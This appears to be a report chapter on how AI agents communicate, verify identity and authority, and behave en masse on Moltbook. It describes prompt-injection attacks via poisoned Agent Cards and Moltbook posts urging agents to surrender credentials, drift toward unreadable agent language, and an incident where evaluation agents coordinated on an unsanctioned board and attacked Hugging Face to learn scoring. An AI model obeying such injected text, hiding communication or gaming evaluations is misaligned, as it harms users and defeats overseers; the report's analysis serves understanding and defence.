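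The performative doesn't specify whether bream counts as sea bass. To agree on that, both agents need the same *ontology*, a formal dictionary of the things they talk about and how these relate. People had to write the dictionaries by hand, agree on them across companies and update them whenever the business changed. Yuan and colleagues blame this dependence for much of the languages' failure to spread, because it made them too rigid for open-ended settings, hard to scale and awkward to combine with the simpler interfaces that web developers were adopting.

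The formal definitions are also hard to enforce between strangers, because FIPA defined its acts partly by what the sender believes and intends. An agent may `inform` only if it believes what it is telling the receiver, but no outsider can inspect a company's agent to see what it believes.

Agents built on language models are much less rigid than older agent systems, because they can handle terms that nobody defined in advance. But this also makes misunderstandings harder to notice. An ACL agent that met an unfamiliar word could reply `not-understood`, and the exchange would stop there. A language model usually guesses a plausible meaning instead, and if the guess is wrong, the error may not be discovered until after the agents have acted on it.

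### Agora lets agents write their own formats

Sander and colleagues explain that Agora's designers, Marro and colleagues, start from a trade-off between versatility, efficiency and portability, which no protocol can maximise at once. Versatility is the range of messages a protocol can carry, efficiency is how little computing and networking it uses, and portability is how easily any agent can adopt it. Plain prose can express anything and needs no preparation, but a language model has to read every message. Ordinary code can process a fixed format with very little computing, but someone has to design the format and write the code first.

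Agora keeps costs down by having agents use prose for unusual requests and a fixed format for frequent ones. The restaurant's and supplier's agents would begin in prose. Since the two businesses trade every day, their agents would soon write a short document listing the fields of an order and what each one means. Each agent would then have its model write code for that format, and the code would handle later orders without the model. If a freezer broke down and the restaurant needed an unusual favour, its agent would go back to prose.

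Negotiating a format saves money only if the exchange recurs often enough. If a prose order costs two cents in model use, an order in the agreed format costs close to nothing, and the negotiation costs a dollar, the format pays for itself after 50 orders. That would take 50 years for a customer who buys fish once a year.

The document is also a natural place to define "confirmed". Yuan and colleagues give Agora full marks for clarification, shared context and checking, but they are scoring what the design makes possible. The agents could still write a document that lists a `status` field without saying what it commits them to. If every pair negotiates separately, 20 companies could also end up with 190 private formats. Having software draft these would be cheaper than building 190 connections by hand, and agents can reuse documents that others have written, but somebody would still have to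 check the results.

ANP includes a negotiation step similar to Agora's, but the other seven protocols that Sander and colleagues examined do not. Sander and colleagues describe Agora as a research prototype that is not yet ready for production.

### Whether people can still read the messages

When agents choose their own formats, people may no longer be able to follow their messages. An auditor can't interpret a log entry such as `{"s":3,"q":40}` without the document that defines `s` and `q`. With Agora this is mainly a record-keeping problem, because the document is in ordinary language and a company can store it with the log.

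Drift during training would be harder to reverse. In 2017, researchers at Facebook trained two programs to bargain with each other and rewarded them for good deals. When both kept learning at the same time, their messages drifted away from normal English. The reward did not favour English, and the programs only had to understand each other. The researchers dealt with this by holding one program fixed while the other learned.

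In a better-known demonstration from 2025, two voice assistants recognised each other as AI during a phone call and switched from English to tones. This is weaker evidence because the developers had programmed the switch, and the tones carried ordinary text that anyone with the right software could decode.

The 2017 result shows that agents' language can drift, but only when they learn together over many rounds with no reward for staying readable. Agents from different companies seldom share training and mainly have human language in common, which should keep their messages to each other fairly plain. The risk looks greater when one company trains its agents as a team, or when agents interact for months and remember their own shorthand. Unreadable language between agents that meet on the open internet is a plausible worry, but there is little direct evidence for it so far.

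### Whether to settle on one standard now

Supporters of early convergence can point to the "protocol wars" of early computer networking. Li and colleagues, whom Sander and colleagues cite, compare the present to that period and call for a unified framework. The longer convergence takes, the more companies will build on losing protocols and have to rebuild later. In the meantime, the largest platforms can set terms for everyone who connects to them. IBM's decision to merge its protocol into A2A shows that rivals can combine while the field is young.

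A2A's first year is the best argument for waiting to standardise. If the industry had frozen the design in mid-2025, agent cards would have had room for only one address, and clients would have had no way to recover a lost task. But even a small change strands some early adopters, as the fifteen cards at the old address show. Sander and colleagues doubt that any single protocol will win in the long run, given the trade-off that Agora's designers described. In the short term, they expect pressure to combine agent-to-agent and agent-to-tool protocols. Later, they expect a stack in which different protocols handle different layers.

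The two positions conflict less when each layer is considered separately. It is reasonable to standardise transport, message format and task states now, because a poor choice there would mostly waste programmers' time, and compatibility modes can ease a later change. Discovery is less ready to standardise. A2A still has no standard registry, although the Linux Foundation's roadmap includes consolidating registry efforts. A card's list of skills also has no defined meaning beyond names, tags and examples, so matching a job to an agent still takes a model's judgement or the developer's own rules, as Ghumare notes.

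A universal dictionary of what agents' terms mean would probably repeat FIPA's mistake. Narrow agreements look more promising in trades where companies make the same kind of deal thousands of times and already have customs about what an accepted order involves. Fish suppliers and restaurants, for example, could agree on what "confirmed" means in their trade before anyone defines it for airlines. Advertising has tried something like this and currently has two approaches, but according to Schlosser neither was running at scale in September 2026.

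## How agents establish who they are dealing with

Suppose the restaurant's usual fish supplier has run out of sea bass. The restaurant's agent searches the web and finds a seller called Harbour Fish, whose agent offers 40 kg for $1,200. Before it orders, the restaurant's agent needs answers to four questions that are easy to confuse:

- Does the message really come from Harbour Fish's agent?
- Who is that agent's principal?
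- What has the principal authorised it to do?
- Is the agent reliable?

A message that really comes from a company's agent can still quote a price that nobody at the company approved, and even a fully authorized agent can sell poor-quality goods.

The signer of a message has a private key, which it keeps secret, and a matching public key, which it publishes. Its software uses the private key to compute a *digital signature* from the exact text, and anyone with the public key can check the signature. The check fails if even one character of the text changes. A valid signature therefore shows that someone with the private key signed this text, but by itself it doesn't show who the signer is.

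Signatures can also help to establish an agent's principal and authority, if somebody who knows the facts signs a statement about them. No signature can show that an agent will do good work. Four mechanisms use signatures in different ways:

| Mechanism | What a valid check shows | Who has to take part |
|---|---|---|
| Signed Agent Card | The holder of a particular key signed this card, and nobody has changed it since | The agent's operator and its clients |
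| Web Bot Auth | A web request comes from a holder of a key published at a particular address | The agent's operator and the website, or a firm that protects the site |
| Verifiable credential | An issuer has vouched for a fact about the holder of a key | Issuers, agents and whoever checks |
| Payment mandate | A user approved a purchase, or set limits that it meets | The shopping agent, the seller and the payment firms |

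### Signed Agent Cards

An Agent Card tells clients where to send their requests, so a fake card can divert work to an attacker. Ghumare describes two attacks that the security company Palo Alto Networks has identified. In *shadowing*, a fake card copies a trusted one and changes only the address. In *context poisoning*, the card's descriptions contain instructions aimed at the client's language model.

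Before signing its card, Harbour Fish's software puts the fields in a fixed order and removes stray spaces, so that the same card always produces the same text. It then signs the text with its private key and attaches the signature, the key's ID and a web address for the public key. The restaurant's agent rebuilds the text, fetches the public key and checks the signature. If an attacker has changed the address on the card, the check fails.

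But the attacker could write a new card, sign it with his own private key and link to the matching public key. The check would then succeed, so the client has to learn from somewhere else which key belongs to Harbour Fish. *A2A Protocol 1.0 at the Gateway* explains that the client also needs a policy on which signers to accept and what to do when a signer withdraws a key. Signing also doesn't stop context poisoning if the signer wrote the malicious instructions.

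Version 1.0 of A2A standardized how Agent Cards are signed, and the official Python and JavaScript kits include the method, but signing cards and checking signatures both remain optional. In the agent framework AG2, developers have to switch on the two separately, according to AG2's *Card Signing*. *A2A agent card*, a page by the website-analysis company Lumar, reports finding no Agent Card on the open web whose publisher can be verified. Lane's catalogue contains hundreds of public cards, so Lumar presumably requires stronger proof of who published them.

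### Web Bot Auth

Websites need to recognise the agents that visit them. This is hard because a program can claim to be any other program, and cloud companies rent the same internet addresses to many customers. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) sets out Web Bot Auth, a proposed standard for signing web requests, for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which standardises internet protocols. Meunier works at Cloudflare, which protects websites from unwanted traffic, and Major works at Google.

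If the restaurant's agent used Web Bot Auth to read Harbour Fish's price list, the process would be as follows:

1. The company that runs the agent publishes its public keys at a fixed address on its own domain.
2. The agent signs its request. The signature covers at least the name of the site it is visiting, the address of the keys, and the times when the signature was created and expires.
3. Harbour Fish's site fetches the keys from that address, checks the signature and stores the keys for later visits.

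The site can now set rules for that address, such as a limit on requests per minute. It doesn't learn whether the agent's operator is honest or what the agent is allowed to do. If one company runs agents for thousands of restaurants, the site may recognise the company without knowing which restaurant's agent sent the request.

The minimum signature applies to a whole site, so someone who copied it could reuse it on the site's other pages until it expired. Meunier and Major recommend a lifetime of no more than 24 hours, while Cloudflare suggests about one minute, according to the explainer *web-bot-auth*. The protocol has no way to revoke a stolen key. The operator can remove the key from the published list, but each site will accept it until the site refreshes its copy of the list.

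Cloudflare already checks these signatures for its customers. The IETF group planned to submit its specifications for approval by the end of April 2026, but in September the protocol was still a working draft. A companion proposal, IETF's *Registry and Signature Agent card* (2026), would let operators publish an agent's purpose and expected request rate. This card is separate from A2A's Agent Card.

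### Credentials from a third party

A *decentralised identifier* (DID) leads to a public key, and its holder can usually create it without a central registrar. It shows that you are dealing with the same party as last time, but not who that party is. A *verifiable credential* is a statement about the holder that someone else has signed, so it can provide that information.

Suppose a food-safety authority has licensed Harbour Fish. The authority signs a credential that contains the DID of the company's agent and the licence's expiry date. When the restaurant's agent asks for proof, it also sends a random number. Harbour Fish's agent returns the credential and signs the number with its private key. The restaurant's agent checks both signatures and that the credential is still valid. A thief who had copied the credential would fail, because he wouldn't have the private key needed to sign the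 number.

The result is only as reliable as the authority's own checks. The restaurant also has to know the authority's key and have a reason to trust the authority, which is harder when the seller is in another country.

The World Wide Web Consortium published version 2.0 of its credential standard in May 2025. Governments may provide some of the credential issuers that are still missing. McConvey (2026) reports in *EUDI Wallet provides baseline target for standards to enable agentic commerce* that the European project WE BUILD and the FIDO Alliance, the industry group behind passkeys, see the EU's digital identity wallets as a foundation for trust in agents. The Agent Network Protocol already uses decentralized identifiers (DIDs), but most of the broader systems for giving agents credentials are still proposals or toolkits.

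### Payment mandates

Harbour Fish needs proof as well, because the restaurant's agent may not have permission to spend $1,200. The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google developed, provides this proof through *mandates*. According to AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, a checkout mandate covers what the agent is buying and a payment mandate covers how much it may pay.

If the restaurant's owner is available, Harbour Fish signs the exact order and sends it to her agent. The agent prepares both mandates and passes them to a *trusted surface*, an approval screen that runs on ordinary code without a language model. The owner reads the order there and signs. The firm that holds her card details checks the payment mandate and releases a payment credential. Harbour Fish checks that the checkout mandate matches the order it signed, and its payment processor checks that the credential is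 for this order.

The owner may be asleep when the fish market opens, so AP2 also lets her sign limits the evening before. In simplified form, with both mandates combined, they might look like this:

```json
{
  "item": "sea bass",
  "minimumKg": 40,
  "maximumTotal": 1200,
  "deliverBy": "Friday",
  "expires": "tomorrow 09:00",
  "agentKey": "(public key of the restaurant's agent)"
}
```

When the owner's agent finds a suitable offer, it signs the final order with its own key. The seller and the payment firms then check the order against the limits she signed. If Harbour Fish's agent persuades hers to pay $1,500, the payment should fail, because ordinary code enforces the limit whatever the language model outputs. The mandate would not prevent a bad deal within the limits, such as paying $1,200 for fish that another seller offers at $900.

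AP2 recommends giving a mandate the shortest expiry that leaves the agent enough time. A mandate that expired each night would have helped the earlier buyer who lowered a spending limit during a negotiation, because the agent would have needed a new one, with the new limit, before closing the deal. Mandates also provide evidence for disputes, although AP2 leaves the dispute process to others. If bream arrives instead of sea bass, the owner has an order for sea bass signed by the seller.

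Mandates need more participants than the other mechanisms, and adoption is at an early stage. The FIDO Alliance (2026) announced in April that it would develop payment standards from AP2 and Mastercard's Verifiable Intent. In July, Lumar's *AP2* rated adoption as "early pilots" and the trend as flat.

Related efforts have multiplied since then. McConvey reported in September that Ant International, Visa and Mastercard are trying to make agent payment protocols work together (*Ant International, Visa, Mastercard work to make agentic protocols interoperable*, 2026). EMVCo, the card industry's technical body, is drafting its own framework for showing what a consumer authorised, according to PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026). Meta and the customer-service company Sierra are working with Instinct, Shopify, Stripe, Walmart and others on a broader standard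 for how personal agents deal with businesses (PYMNTS, *Meta and Sierra Build Standard for How Personal Agents Interact With Businesses*, 2026).

Consumers have started using agents before these standards are in place. Birch (2026), in *Trust Me, I'm an Agent*, reports that 10 million people in the US downloaded Meta's Muse agent in 40 days, and that shopping was its most common use.

### Passing authority to another agent

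The restaurant's agent might hand the purchase to a specialist buying agent. Harbour Fish would then have to check that the owner authorised the first agent and that this agent could pass on her authority. AP2's designers think mandates could support this, but the current version doesn't cover it. IETF's *A2A Trust* (2026), an early draft, states that no current standard specifies how a service can verify an agent that another agent has created, or check whether its permissions grew in the process.

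*InterSAGE* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a proposed set of security protocols, gives every agent an identity card that lists the maximum permissions it can ever have. An agent that delegates work issues a new card, whose permissions must be a subset of its own, so authority can never grow as work is passed on.

For example, the owner might let her agent order fish and vegetables for up to $1,200, and that agent might let the buying agent order only fish, for up to $500. If someone later sets the buying agent's own limit to $5,000 by mistake, Harbour Fish should still refuse an order above $500. Revoking the first agent's card would also cancel every card that descends from it.

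### How a seller can fake a reputation

The restaurant's agent might check Harbour Fish's ratings from other agents to judge whether the seller will deliver. Suppose only two real customers have bought from Harbour Fish, and both report failure. The seller then creates 30 agents with separate keys, and each reports success. Now 30 of the 32 ratings, or 94%, are positive. This is a *Sybil attack*, in which one party poses as many independent identities.

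All 32 signatures are valid, but they prove only that 32 keys signed the reports, not that 32 customers did. If the marketplace traces the 30 agents to the seller and discards their reports, the score falls to 0%. If it discards only 20 of those reports, the score is still 10 ÷ 12, or 83%.

The attack is easiest for sellers with few real customers. A seller with two genuine failures needs 18 fake successes to reach a 90% score, while one with 200 failures needs 1,800. Buyers therefore have the most reason to doubt a high score when the seller has little history.

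Marketplaces can make fake ratings more expensive by accepting ratings only after a purchase. A seller can still buy from itself, but it pays the marketplace's fee each time. With a 5% fee, 30 fake orders of $50 would cost $75, while 30 of $1,200 would cost $1,800. Giving large purchases more weight therefore makes sense, although it also gives large customers more influence.

A seller with a bad score can also abandon its identity and start again. Web Bot Auth doesn't try to prevent this, because Meunier and Major designed it for honest operators who want websites to recognise them. Buyers can distrust all newcomers, but this punishes honest new businesses too. The number of accounts is also a poor guide to the number of people behind them, as was the case on Moltbook, a social network for agents.

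### Proposed registries

Several research groups want registries to check agents before others can find them. *A Scalable Trust Discovery Architecture for the Internet of Agents* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) proposes a design based on the domain name system, which turns web addresses into the numbers that computers use. A central *root* keeps a list of trusted registries. Each registry checks that an applicant controls its web domain, then publishes the agent's details and keeps a log of changes. A *resolver* collects these details and answers searches such as "find an agent that sells fish".

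The researchers built a prototype and tested it with Alibaba's agent platform. Registering an agent took 58 milliseconds on average and finding one took 25, though the slowest 1% of searches took at least 165. The prototype handled more than 19,000 registrations and 29,000 searches per second. These tests suggest that speed need not be an obstacle, but they did not measure how well the system resists impostors. Zhang and colleagues also acknowledge that a correctly registered agent may still behave badly.

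Their design assumes that everyone accepts the same root. Most of the researchers work at the China Internet Network Information Center, which manages China's .cn domain, and their example registry uses a .cn address. Other countries may not want a Chinese body to decide which registries count as trusted, just as China may object to an American one. Checking domains also does little to stop Sybil attacks, because a domain often costs only about $10 a year. Harbour Fish could register 30 for around $300.

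Project NANDA, which began at MIT, keeps its central index small. Each entry points to a separate signed description called AgentFacts, which can include the agent's addresses, abilities and third-party credentials, though clients still have to decide whose credentials to trust. The operator can update the description without changing the index, and the system is designed to replace or revoke keys in under a second. The index can also point to agents in other registries, so companies don't all have to join one directory.

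InterSAGE requires more information than either. Its identity card ties an agent to its developer, its code, its operator and the setting it runs in, and a Global Agent Registry signs the card. An attacker who took over an operator's account could not pass off different code as the original. Separate credentials cover each skill or tool the agent advertises.

Zou and colleagues present InterSAGE in a position paper, with no speed tests, formal proofs or simulated attacks. They argue from their own analysis of the designs that it would withstand failures that defeat rival systems. They accept that anyone who stole the registry's main key could do catastrophic damage. Agents also have little reason to join until many others have, although Zou and colleagues suggest that companies could start with the identity cards alone.

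### What personal agents should reveal

A personal agent can often identify who is asking for information. Suppose a colleague's agent asks Maya's agent whether she is free at three on Thursday, when she has a hospital appointment. A signature can confirm that the request comes from the colleague's agent, but it doesn't determine how much that agent should be told. In this case, Maya's agent only needs to answer "no" and can keep the reason private.

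Some credential formats support such narrow answers by letting the holder reveal one field and hide the rest. AP2 uses such a format and requires shopping agents to reveal only what each check needs. The restaurant owner's spending limit can therefore stay in the payment mandate, where the payment firms check it and the seller need not see it. A seller who knew the limit would have less reason to offer a lower price. InterSAGE, by contrast, currently shows an agent's full identity details to the other side. As a future improvement, Zou and colleagues suggest *zero-knowledge proofs*, which would let an agent prove it meets a requirement without revealing the underlying data.

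Even narrow answers can reveal a lot if a counterparty asks enough questions. A working week of five eight-hour days has 80 half-hour slots, so 80 yes-or-no questions would reveal every slot when Maya is busy. Her agent could limit how many questions each counterparty may ask, but someone with many identities could get around the limit.

Maya's agent also has to apply these rules correctly, but in tests that Reid and colleagues cite, models often leaked private information despite instructions. Ordinary code can block whole categories of requests, such as by refusing to release anything from Maya's medical records until she approves, though it can't judge every request, as Hylak's dish-soap example showed.

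### Whether agents need verified owners

Many of these problems would be easier to solve if every agent had a verified person behind it. The 30 fake customers would count as one, and a dishonest seller banned from a marketplace couldn't return under a new name. Victims would also have someone to pursue. In the FIDO Alliance's announcement, an executive at Prove Identity calls for a record that "ties every transaction back to a real, verified human". The company sells identity checks, so it would benefit from such a rule.

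How much this would help depends on how identities are verified. InterSAGE would accept a login through a service such as Google or GitHub, which shows control of an account. One person can have several accounts, so Harbour Fish might still pose as 30 customers. Passport checks would make this harder, but a seller could pay 30 people to lend their names.

Stricter checks also reduce privacy. If every request carried a personal key, websites could link a person's visits and learn that the same user had asked about a disease, a divorce lawyer and a new job. Meunier and Major warn against keys tied to individuals for this reason and prefer keys that represent a company or a role. Verification would also shut out people who lack an accepted identity document or can't open an account with an approved provider.

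InterSAGE would also be harder for people who run their own agents, because its registry records a digest of each agent's code, a short fingerprint that changes whenever the code does. Someone who modified an OpenClaw agent at home would need a new card to match. Web Bot Auth is easier for hobbyists, who need only a web address and a key. Its draft warns that a missing signature is not evidence of bad intent, but it leaves websites free to refuse unsigned requests. If the large companies that protect websites refused them by default, agents would have to sign in practice.

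Requiring a verified owner is hard to justify for an agent that only reads public pages. An agent placing an order needs to prove that it has permission to pay, but it can do so without telling the seller its owner's name. A site that accepts ratings needs proof of purchase and some assurance that each person is counted only once. A credential could provide that assurance without revealing a name, if buyers trust the issuer to check for duplicates. The case for verifying owners is strongest for agents that sell goods, take deposits or sign contracts, since the businesses behind them usually have to identify themselves already.

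## What agents have done when they met in large numbers

When thousands of agents with different owners share one space, they might organise themselves in ways that none of the owners planned. Four kinds of behaviour would be evidence of this:

- *Stable roles*: agents keep to different jobs that nobody gave them, such as checking what others write.
- *Shared norms*: a group develops its own habits, and newcomers pick them up.
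- *Mutual influence*: what one agent writes changes what others write or do later.
- *Unassigned joint action*: agents work together on something that no person asked for.

Agents can behave alike without having influenced each other. Many run on the same few models and follow the same instructions, so they can write similar posts without reading anyone else's. One person may also own hundreds of them. Researchers have to rule out both explanations before they can conclude that the agents organised anything.

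### Moltbook and its owners

The largest public case is Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in late January 2026. As on Reddit, agents write posts in topic communities, called *submolts*, comment on each other's posts and vote. Within days the site had posts about machine consciousness, manifestos against humanity and a crustacean-themed religion called Crustafarianism. Elon Musk called it "the very early stages of the singularity", as Li (2026) recounts in *The Moltbook Illusion*.

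Owners could bring their agents to Moltbook by installing a file of instructions. According to *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026), the file tells an OpenClaw agent to download a checklist from Moltbook's server every 30 minutes and carry it out. The agent reads the feed, may comment or post, and then stops until the next round. The instructions also encourage it to "be the friend who shows up".

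Moltbook reported more than 1.5 million registered agents, but the security firm Wiz found only about 17,000 people behind them, an average of 88 agents each. An owner could register agents in bulk with a simple script. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026) counted 184,909 agents that posted or commented at least once between 27 January and 6 October, about 12% of those registered.

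Most of these agents soon became inactive. The number of agents active each week peaked near 124,000 during the launch and later fell by more than 90%. In March, Meta announced that it was buying Moltbook and that the two founders would join its Superintelligence Labs, as Sobhan (2026) reports in *Meta to acquire Moltbook, social media site for AI agents*. In October, the site still had about 10,000 new posts a day, but only a few dozen agents a day posted or commented for the first time.

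### Many posts, little conversation

In *Humans welcome to observe*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) sorted 44,411 posts from Moltbook's first five days by topic. They used a language model whose labels matched human annotators' labels about 92% of the time on a test sample. Greetings, small talk and other socialising made up 32% of posts. Another 20% were general opinions, 12% were about technology and 11% were about agents' own identity or consciousness.

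The agents seldom returned each other's comments. Researchers measure this with *reciprocity*, the share of links between agents that run both ways. If agent A comments on agent B's post, the link is reciprocal when B also comments on a post by A. Li found a reciprocity of 1.1% in Moltbook's first days, while *Agents in the Wild* (Zhang, Mei and colleagues, 2026) found 4.1% over much the same period. Zerhoudi and colleagues found 3.3% over 40 days and cite figures of 22% to 60% for human platforms. Spam accounts for some of the gap, since a script that comments on thousands of posts creates thousands of one-way links.

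Conversations were also shallow. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that 91% of agents whose posts drew comments never commented in their own threads. In 86% of threads, no comment received a reply. This was less common in larger discussions. De Marzo and colleagues found that only 13% of those with at least 25 comments had no replies to comments. But the longest chain of replies in these discussions was typically just three comments, and it didn't get longer as the number of comments grew.

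De Marzo and colleagues also found patterns familiar from human social media. A few posts drew most of the comments, and ten-hour-old posts received comments at roughly a tenth of the rate of one-hour-old posts. These patterns are weak evidence of social behaviour, because a feed that favours new and popular posts could produce much the same result.

### Whether the agents influenced each other

An agent could learn from posts without replying to them. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) tested for this and found that, despite a huge volume of interaction, agents barely changed what they wrote in response to one another. No agents gained lasting influence over the rest either.

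*Mind Viruses* (2026) looked for posts that spread by persuading agents to repeat them. Its dataset held 1.4 million posts up to 18 March, half of which mentioned a single cryptocurrency token that spammers were promoting. Among the rest, a keyword search and a language model found about 2,000 attempts at self-spreading posts, written by about 400 accounts. The most prominent attempt advertised a submolt and included a block of text for readers to copy into their own posts. For each message that appeared to have spread widely, one or a few agents had written most of the copies.

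Lasting local habits are also hard to find. *Lexical Persistence Without Semantic Entrenchment in AI Agent Communities* (2026) tested whether 20 submolts kept using their own characteristic words over time, and found no statistically significant effect in any of them. The test used only 50 words per submolt, so it could have missed a weak effect.

In *MoltNet*, Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026) analyse a month of activity by 148,000 agents and report, by contrast, that agents responded strongly to social rewards and adopted and enforced the norms of particular communities. This is hard to reconcile with Zerhoudi and colleagues' finding that more than 90% of submolts covered every topic in roughly equal proportions. The findings could both be right if agents copied a submolt's usual style or format while writing about any topic.

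Zerhoudi and colleagues found that Moltbook's own instruction files had a much clearer influence on the agents. They used archived copies to date six changes to the files and compared the agents' behaviour before and after each one. New rate limits and content filters had an immediate effect, and a redesigned checklist halved the number of daily posts in March. Advice to upvote good posts had no effect until it became a step in the checklist. Thousands of agents changed their behaviour together because they had downloaded the same file. Someone who saw only the posts could easily mistake this change for a new social norm.

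Moltbook's results may not hold for every network of agents. *An Empirical Study of Collective Behaviors and Social Dynamics* (Macy, 2026) examined 7 million posts and interactions among 32,000 agents on Chirper.ai, an earlier social network for language models. Over a year, these agents did influence each other, and they tended to connect with agents similar to themselves, as people do.

### Who was behind the viral posts

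Li, of Tsinghua University, used the timing of posts to try to separate what agents did by themselves from what their owners told them to do. A timer makes OpenClaw agents check Moltbook, so Li reasoned that an agent left alone would post at fairly even intervals, and that a person stepping in would make them less regular.

For each account with at least three posts, Li calculated the *coefficient of variation*, which is the standard deviation of the gaps between posts divided by the average gap. Suppose one agent's posts are 4, 4, 5 and 3 hours apart, and another's are 12 minutes, 11 hours, 18 minutes and 4.5 hours apart. Both have an average gap of 4 hours, but the coefficient is about 0.2 for the steady agent and 1.1 for the erratic one. Li treated a coefficient below 0.5 as a sign of autonomous posting and one above 1.0 as a sign of human prompting. Of the 7,807 accounts with enough posts,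 27% counted as autonomous, 37% counted as human-prompted, and 37% fell in between.

Li then found the earliest post on each of six themes that had gone viral. The accounts that first posted about consciousness, Crustafarianism and cryptocurrency all had irregular timing. The author of the earliest anti-human post scored 0.88, in the ambiguous range. The accounts that first mentioned secret languages and "my human" had posted too little to classify. Moltbook's own instructions suggested that agents share something they had done for "your human". Li attributes the viral themes to people mainly because none of them started with a clearly autonomous account.

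Li used an outage as a second test. A security breach took Moltbook offline on 31 January, and owners had to log their agents in again when it returned on 3 February. Irregular accounts made up 88% of those that posted in the first six hours, compared with 37% overall. Li took this as confirmation that people were actively running these accounts.

The outage could have produced that result. It lasted about 68 hours by Li's start and end times, though Li puts it at 44. Any agent that posted both before and after the outage had a gap at least that long in its record. An agent with ten other gaps of exactly four hours would score about 1.9 because of the outage alone. Unless Li left that gap out of the calculation, many agents that otherwise posted at perfectly regular intervals would have counted as human-prompted.

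Erratic timing can also come from a script. Zerhoudi and colleagues looked at the 100 most active agents still running near the end of their study. Ninety-nine had irregular timing, but they typically acted every few minutes or faster, and one had made 58,995 posts and comments. Nobody types at that rate, so the posts came from scripts, which a person presumably wrote or started. Li's method cannot distinguish a post that someone wrote from one that a program produced in an uneven burst.

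Evidence independent of Li's calculation also points to human involvement. The news site 404 Media found that Moltbook's exposed database allowed people to post as any agent. Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute found that several viral screenshots either traced back to human marketing accounts or showed posts that had never appeared on the site. Zhang, Mei and colleagues found that activity peaked during North American and European business hours, although agents can post at any hour.

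People therefore probably started much of the most dramatic material, but the evidence seldom shows who wrote a particular post. *Looking for Something Weird to Happen* (2026) points out that Moltbook does not record whether an owner drafted or edited a post. Owners' involvement was not always deceptive. The same paper suggests that their continued steering may help keep agents' posts from growing more alike.

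Zhang, Mei and colleagues describe Crustafarianism as a religion that emerged organically, with its own tenets and a lobster god. Li's result doesn't rule out that agents developed the idea after a person introduced it. But the religion's submolt had only 51 subscribers and 153 posts, so few agents seem to have joined.

### How much of the content was harmful

In *When Agents Talk*, 10a Labs (2026) classified 228,684 posts and judged 18.3% of them harmful. Jiang and colleagues' categories of harmful posts add up to almost the same share of an earlier, smaller sample. Both teams used language models to label posts as toxic (such as insults), manipulative (such as appeals to fear or demands for obedience) or malicious (such as scams or attempts to steal passwords).

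| Study | Posts | Toxic | Manipulative | Malicious | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jiang and colleagues | 44,376, up to 31 January | 10.4% | 6.7% | 1.4% | 18.6% |
| 10a Labs | 228,684, up to 13 February | 3.7% | 12.9% | 1.5% | 18.3% |

The 10a Labs total includes a few harmful posts that received no specific label.

The two studies' totals agree partly by luck, because the studies differ widely on how many posts were toxic and how many were manipulative. 10a Labs assigned a post with several problems to the most severe category, and it warns that its manipulative category may include too many posts. Jiang and colleagues rated another 8.4% of posts as "edgy", a level that covered things such as irony and mild provocation. Counting those as harmful would raise their total to 27%. The estimates for malicious posts are more reliable, because both are close to 1.5% and a cybersecurity expert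 at 10a Labs reviewed the posts its model had flagged as malicious.

Other studies used different measures. Zhang, Mei and colleagues searched posts and comments for patterns typical of attacks and found them in 3 to 4%. They also report that 29% of posts touched on safety, but that includes posts that discussed the subject or warned others. Results also depend on when the posts were made. In one busy hour on 31 January, Jiang and colleagues classed 67% of posts as harmful.

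Even a small share of malicious posts matters when the agents reading them can run commands and install software. 10a Labs found posts that urged agents to hand over credentials, send their traffic through a stranger's server or install unvetted add-ons. Many of these appeared in ordinary discussions of how to make agents work better, where an agent looking for help might read them.

It is less clear how often agents obeyed. Zhang, Mei and colleagues classified about 5% of replies to attack posts as compliant and 7.5% as defensive, such as warnings. Another 17% treated the attack as an interesting philosophical topic. A compliant reply doesn't prove the agent did anything outside Moltbook, and an agent could follow an instruction without replying.

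Zhang, Mei and colleagues also report that attack posts scored six times as high as normal ones, but this is probably weak evidence of what agents preferred. The top post had more than 730,000 upvotes, although their dataset contained only 27,269 agents. Three of the four highest-scoring attack posts came from accounts that Li links to a single operator. Those accounts and a fourth wrote 32% of all the comments in Li's data, almost all on one day. Zerhoudi and colleagues, who collected data for longer, found no post with more than 7,858 upvotes, so the platform may have corrected the inflated scores.

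### Where agents have coordinated

Groups of language models can develop shared norms. In *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) had groups of 24 to 200 agents play a naming game. In each round, two randomly chosen agents each picked a name, such as a letter, from the same list. They gained points if their choices matched and lost points if they didn't. Each agent could see its own recent rounds, but nobody told it that it was part of a larger group.

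When paired agents played a game in which they had to choose the same letter as a name, whole groups settled on one letter. If one agent chose K and its partner chose M, both lost points and learned what the other had chosen. In later rounds, agents tended to repeat whatever had recently produced a match, so a letter that got ahead by chance became a safer choice for everyone. Groups also favoured some letters over others even when agents tested alone showed no such preference, and a committed minority could switch a group to a new letter.

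Agents seem to need more help to take on different roles. In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Riedl (2025) used a game in which each agent guesses a number and the guesses must add up to a hidden target. The agents cannot talk to each other, and after each round they learn only whether the total was too high or too low. If every agent lowers its guess at once, the total may drop too far, so the group benefits when its members react differently.

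Without further instructions, Riedl's agents showed little coordination of this kind. When Riedl gave each one a persona, the agents began to differ in stable ways. Their guesses complemented each other only when Riedl also told them to think about what the others might do. The agents worked out the details of their roles themselves, but only after the prompts had pushed them towards having roles.

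Agents in the AI Village, the public experiment that produced the phantom contact list, have also built discovery files to help other agents find what they need, much as an Agent Card does. These files are more practical than anything in the two games. But the Village's agents work as a team, so their cooperation is less surprising than it would be among strangers.

The strongest evidence that agents act together without being assigned to comes from an OpenAI evaluation in July 2026, in which the agents were supposed to work in isolation. METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, found in August that about 1,200 of them had exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unsanctioned message board, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*. About 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, apparently to learn how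 the evaluation was scored. Redwood Research adds in its account of the investigation that the agents pursued collective projects and developed their own ways of coordinating. It also notes that OpenAI has described agents using such boards in training since May, so the July case was not the only one.

### Goals, memory and feedback

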